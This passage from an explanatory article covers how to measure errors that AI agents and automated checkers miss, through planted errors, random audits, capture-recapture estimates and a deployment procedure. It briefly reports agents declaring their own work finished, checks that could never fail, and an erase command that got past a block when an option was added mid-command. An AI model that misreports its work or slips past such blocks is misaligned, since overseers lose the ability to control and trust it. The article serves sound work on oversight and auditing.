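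Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the study can't show how much of a reader's time pooling the systems would waste. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors. Someone would have to read all 3,641 comments from the 11 systems, about 364 per paper, though many would be duplicates and others would concern real flaws in the original papers. Litvak also only spot-checked the planted errors.

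### Which errors the checkers find

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) did measure false alarms, and it separated errors by type. The team planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, then tested 12 systems, including their own, Skepthical. These are the highest detection rates any system achieved.

| Planted error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
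|---|---|---|
| Numbers, such as percentages that add up to more than 100 | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics, such as a flipped sign | 76% | 91% |
| General problems, such as an abstract that contradicts the results | 82% | 84% |
| Citations, such as a misreported finding | 47% | 60% |

Numerical errors are the easiest to catch because a program can recalculate the numbers, but the agent has to run the calculation. Given detailed instructions, Claude Code wrote 21 scripts and found 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. With the same tools but only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it wrote no scripts and found 42%.

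Citation errors are harder to catch because the evidence is in another paper. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical's software always retrieves them, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models' built-in knowledge already covered that literature. Skepthical's specialist checks missed numerical and citation errors mainly because they never selected the statements for checking. A report that lists no errors therefore covers only the statements the checker selected.

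Checkers that use different methods complement each other best. On numerical errors in astrophysics, Skepthical found 80% and Claude Code 91%, and the correlation between their detections was about 0.04. Together, they would catch about 98%. On citations, where the correlation was equally low, they would catch about 60%. Across all types of error, the pair with the most similar detections, with a correlation of 0.54, was a hosted review service and a group of models each given the one-sentence request.

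For most systems, the judges found fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers to be clearly false. Mathematics flags were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, although part of Skepthical itself judged those flags. As with the terminal agents, a larger share of the flags would be false on work with fewer real errors.

Automatic checkers are good at exposing an error that conflicts with information they already have, such as a total that doesn't add up or a claim that the screenshots contradict. They are much worse when the contradicting evidence is in a document they haven't opened, and two similar models may both accept the same misreading of an ambiguous request.

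Automatic checkers are worst at noticing omissions. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were ones he had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. The models had found nearly all of his first set of planted errors, so he had to start deleting text to make the test difficult. About half of the silent security failures that Bai and colleagues confirmed were also omissions.

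Code can find an omission if it has a list of what must be present. The wholesaler can require a line in the order record for every line of the customer's purchase order, so that code catches a dropped item even if no model notices it. Someone has to know in advance what belongs on the list, which is easy for an order and much harder for a research summary.

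## How to measure errors that nobody has reported

A firm that combines reviewers, escalation and automatic checks still needs to know how many errors get past all of them, and its existing records won't show this. People complain only when they notice an error and have a reason to report it. A restaurant will probably call if the wholesaler's agent charges it too much, but it may not notice being charged too little, or may keep quiet about it. A closed ticket shows only that somebody, possibly the agent itself, declared the work finished. Programmers revert a change only after they find a fault in it.

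Error counts also depend on how hard people look. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, logged 118 failures over about six weeks by the AI agents that maintained a personal archive, and 35 of them were found in two full audits on a single day. Last month's count is also nearly always incomplete, because silent failures can take a long time to notice. In Wu's system, noticing one took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

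A count of reported errors depends on both how many errors occur and what share of them people report. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, note that one inspector's counts can't separate the number of defects from the share the inspector finds. Four complaints per thousand updates could mean four errors that customers always report, or 40 errors that they report a tenth of the time. Collecting more months of complaints won't show which is true.

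### Random audits of accepted work

The most direct method is to pick updates at random from those that passed every check and have an auditor compare each with the customer's original order. If a share *u* of accepted updates is wrong and the auditor never misses an error, the chance of finding no errors in *n* audits is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *u* gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with finding no errors. After 600 audits without an error, that rate is about 0.5%, roughly the uncaught error rate the wholesaler can tolerate.

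Auditors miss errors as well. If they catch only a share *a* of them, the 95% bound is approximately

$$u_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{a\,n}$$

If auditors catch 40% of errors, about the share of silent defects that programmers caught, 600 clean audits show only that the error rate is below 1.25%. Lowering that bound to 0.5% takes about 1,500 clean audits. It usually takes less work to improve the audit, for example by giving the auditor the original order instead of the agent's summary.

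Even a good agent's audit sample will often contain an error. If two accepted updates in a thousand are wrong, a sample of 600 has only a 30% chance of containing no errors. The firm can still show that the error rate is below 0.5%, but it needs a larger sample.

| Errors the auditors find | Audits needed if they catch every error | Audits needed if they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 1,500 |
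| 1 | 950 | 2,370 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 3,150 |
| 3 | 1,550 | 3,880 |

The firm has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose a manager plans 600 audits, finds one error and extends the sample to 950. An agent exactly at the 0.5% limit would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that chance again. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulates evaluators who recalculate an ordinary 95% interval after every case, up to 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the simulations. A *confidence sequence*, a wider kind of interval designed for continuous monitoring, did so in 99.5%.

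### Auditing some cases more than others

An audit can check some kinds of updates more often than others, as long as every update has a known chance of selection above zero. Over six months the wholesaler might process 600 large orders and 5,400 small ones, and audit half of the large ones and one in 18 of the small ones, or 300 of each. If the auditors find three errors among the large orders and one among the small, each large-order error stands for two and the small-order error stands for 18. The estimate is 24 errors in 6,000 updates, or 0.4%. Dividing four errors by 600 audits would give 0.67%, because large orders make up half of the sample but only a tenth of all updates.

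Ameur and colleagues recommend randomized human audits as the default, combined with an automatic checker that scores every case. Applied to errors, their estimate is

$$\hat{u} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(y_i - m_i)\right]$$

Here *m_i* is the predicted chance that update *i* is wrong, given the checker's verdict. *R_i* is 1 if someone audited the update and 0 otherwise, *φ_i* is the chance that it was selected for an audit, and *y_i* is 1 if the auditor found it wrong. Setting every *m_i* to zero gives the weighted count above. A good checker makes the estimate more precise, and a bad one doesn't bias it, because the audits correct its mistakes. But the formula assumes that the auditors are always right, so their catch rate still matters.

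In a partly synthetic test with four agents, random audits kept the average error in estimated success rates below 0.3 percentage points. Measuring the checker's error rates once and using them to correct its verdicts on everything else gave average errors as high as 24.5 points, and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts.

The correction fails when the checker's accuracy depends on the work being checked. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three model judges on web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but a catch rate measured on simple orders is a poor guide to the rate on complicated ones.

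### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Measuring the auditors' catch rate requires errors whose locations somebody already knows. In the 1970s, programmers started adding known bugs to programs and counting how many the testers found, a method called *error seeding*. The idea came from radar stations, where artificial aircraft kept operators alert and showed how many they missed.

Suppose the wholesaler plants 50 errors among its updates, and its checks catch 40 of them along with 16 real ones. If the checks also catch 80% of real errors, there were about 20 real errors, and four got through. If they catch real errors only half as often as planted ones, there were 40 real errors, and 24 got through, so the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

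Airports have the most experience measuring unreported errors. In *threat image projection*, the X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports it. The screener gets immediate feedback and then inspects the bag again without the image. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

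Individual scores need a lot of data, though. About 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before scores affect someone's job. By the formula they tested, reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 images. A few dozen planted errors would let the wholesaler rate its whole team, but not fairly rank individual clerks.

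Planted threats also don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images, and 34% of the images appeared to contain an artifact or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. A screener who learns to spot these signs will score well without getting better at finding weapons. The US Transportation Security Administration's testers start again with harder tests once officers consistently discover their methods, according to the agency's *Covert Testing*.

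### When planted errors are easier than real ones

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran the same AI documentation audit on real and planted errors. The archive already contained 47 statements that had gone out of date. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added 20 false ones and kept the edits out of the version history so that the auditing models couldn't see which files had changed. Each model ran three times.

| Model | Share of planted errors found | Share of real errors found |
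|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 41% |

The Sonnet audit missed half of the real errors but only a fifth of the planted ones, so relying on the planted errors would have understated its miss rate. The true gap may be wider, because an earlier AI audit had found 22 of the 47 real errors, and those 22 were probably easier than average for a model to find. The test covered one archive and a small set of planted errors, but the gap appeared for all three models.

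Planted errors aren't always easier to find than natural ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports that people found 54 of 97 errors (56%) that spreadsheet users had made naturally, similar to the rates in studies with planted errors.

Part of the solution is to measure each kind of error separately. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's test, the audits found every planted mismatch in a job schedule but only a third of the wrong descriptions of what a program does. Suppose the wholesaler plants 40 wrong figures and ten misread requests, and its checks catch 36 of the figures and two of the requests. The overall catch rate is 76%. If the checks then find nine real wrong figures and three real misread requests, the overall rate implies that about four errors got through. The separate rates, 90% for wrong figures and 20% for misread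 requests, imply that 13 got through, one wrong figure and 12 misread requests.

Litvak suggests the same correction for errors in scientific papers, but points out that it fails for any kind of error the checks never catch. The checks find no real examples of that kind either, so there is no count to multiply. Only an audit by a different method can show that such errors exist.

The wholesaler's best source of realistic planted errors is its own past mistakes, entered the same way as the originals and kept from reaching the warehouse. It also needs to plant enough of them, because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how many errors auditors catch. If they catch 20 of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. At 28%, 600 audits that find no errors put the upper bound on the error rate at about 1.8%.

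Repeating a test on the same planted errors adds less information than it appears to. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But its three runs on each flawed system always agreed, so the 72 runs amounted to 24 independent trials. The 95% interval for the catch rate was therefore 80% to 99%.

### Breaking the system to test the alarms

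Planted errors measure how often a working check catches mistakes, but they don't replace Wu's practice of breaking whatever a check guards to confirm that the check fails. Besides the 67 empty checks, this practice exposed others that could never fail because they searched for a piece of text and found it in their own code.

An alarm test has to check that the alarm reaches a person. Wu's messaging gateway once stayed down for nine hours despite three safeguards. A quiet-hours filter blocked the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. A monitoring program wrote a warning to a log without alerting anyone, and a restart program reported success without checking that the gateway was working. A test during office hours would have missed the problem with the quiet-hours filter.

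An alarm that catches one form of a failure can miss others. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's system blocked the usual form of a command that erases unsaved work, but adding an option in the middle of the command got it past the block. Wu later tested his checks with 16 acts of sabotage, ten that replayed known incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. They caught all 16 only after he added more checks in response to the first attempts.

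### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Two reviewers who examine the same work independently can provide an estimate without any planted errors. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%, which suggests a catch rate of 75% overall. The 30 errors would then be three-quarters of the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40$$

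Together they found 36 different errors, so about four remain unseen. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations, and Gadrich and Katriel note that software testers use it widely too. The estimate's standard error here is about three, so the number of unseen errors could be anywhere from none to about ten.

The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Suppose there are really 60 errors, 30 easy ones that each reviewer catches 90% of the time and 30 hard ones that each catches 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 30 errors, and about 25 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 37 instead of 60. The reviewers seem thorough because their lists overlap so much, but the overlap is mainly easy errors. Errors that neither reviewer can see, like the 12 real errors that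 all nine of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's audits missed, don't affect the estimate at all.

False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If the first reviewer also lists ten correct updates as errors, the formula gives 53 instead of 40, so someone has to confirm each finding before counting it. The estimate of 40 is best treated as a minimum, and if the two lists differ a lot, that is a good reason to keep looking for errors.

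### A procedure for deployment

The wholesaler could combine these methods as follows.

1. Choose the tolerable uncaught rate. With its costs, the loss formula gives about five errors per thousand updates that the agent handles. Errors that could ruin the firm or a customer need their own, much lower limit.
2. Estimate the detection rate for each kind of error. Before launch, plant about 50 errors of each common kind in a copy of the system, and break each check once to confirm that the alarm reaches a clerk. If the checks miss nearly all errors of one kind, add a check for it or leave that work to people.
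3. Set the escalation threshold. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among the cases that nobody reviews as the overall error rate, times the share of errors that the review misses, divided by the share of cases left unreviewed. If the agent errs on 2% of updates and the quarter it hands over contains 60% of its errors, the rate among the rest is 0.02 × 0.4 / 0.75, or about 1.1%. The checks must then catch about 54% of those errors for the agent to break even. As Ahuja did, the firm should test the threshold on cases that it didn't use to choose it. With hindsight, the 49% review burden for the set-up with stated confidence would have looked like 40%.
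4. Audit accepted work at random, with the sample size fixed in advance. If the error rate is above the limit, hand over more cases or stop the agent. Add every error the audit finds to the collection used for planting.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 when the model, its instructions, the order forms or the mix of customers changes. Ameur and colleagues' guarantee holds only for an agent that stays the same, so clean audits of the old model can't count towards the sample for the new one.

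The last step is awkward for a small firm because at 100 audits a month, 600 audits take six months, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then. It is better to do most of the auditing in the first weeks after a change and then reduce it to a small regular sample. The firm can also replay its old failures on the new model. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. In three of the four tasks that the agent finished, the old mistake didn't recur even without the fix, but three runs per version are too few to justify removing a safeguard.

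### Rare errors with very high costs

Suppose again that an uncaught error costing $300,000 occurs once in 100,000 tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, an auditor would have to check about 300,000 tasks and find no such error. At 1,000 updates a month, the wholesaler would need 25 years to process that many.

Auditing only the dangerous cases takes less work but just as long. If such errors can occur only in the largest 1% of orders, auditing 3,000 of those orders and finding no such errors would be enough, but at ten a month the orders would take 25 years to arrive. Planting errors can test whether the checks catch the kinds of disaster that someone has imagined, but it can't measure how often the agent causes one. The wholesaler can instead have a clerk call the customer to confirm each of these large orders before it ships, and set a limit in the order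 system that the agent can't override.
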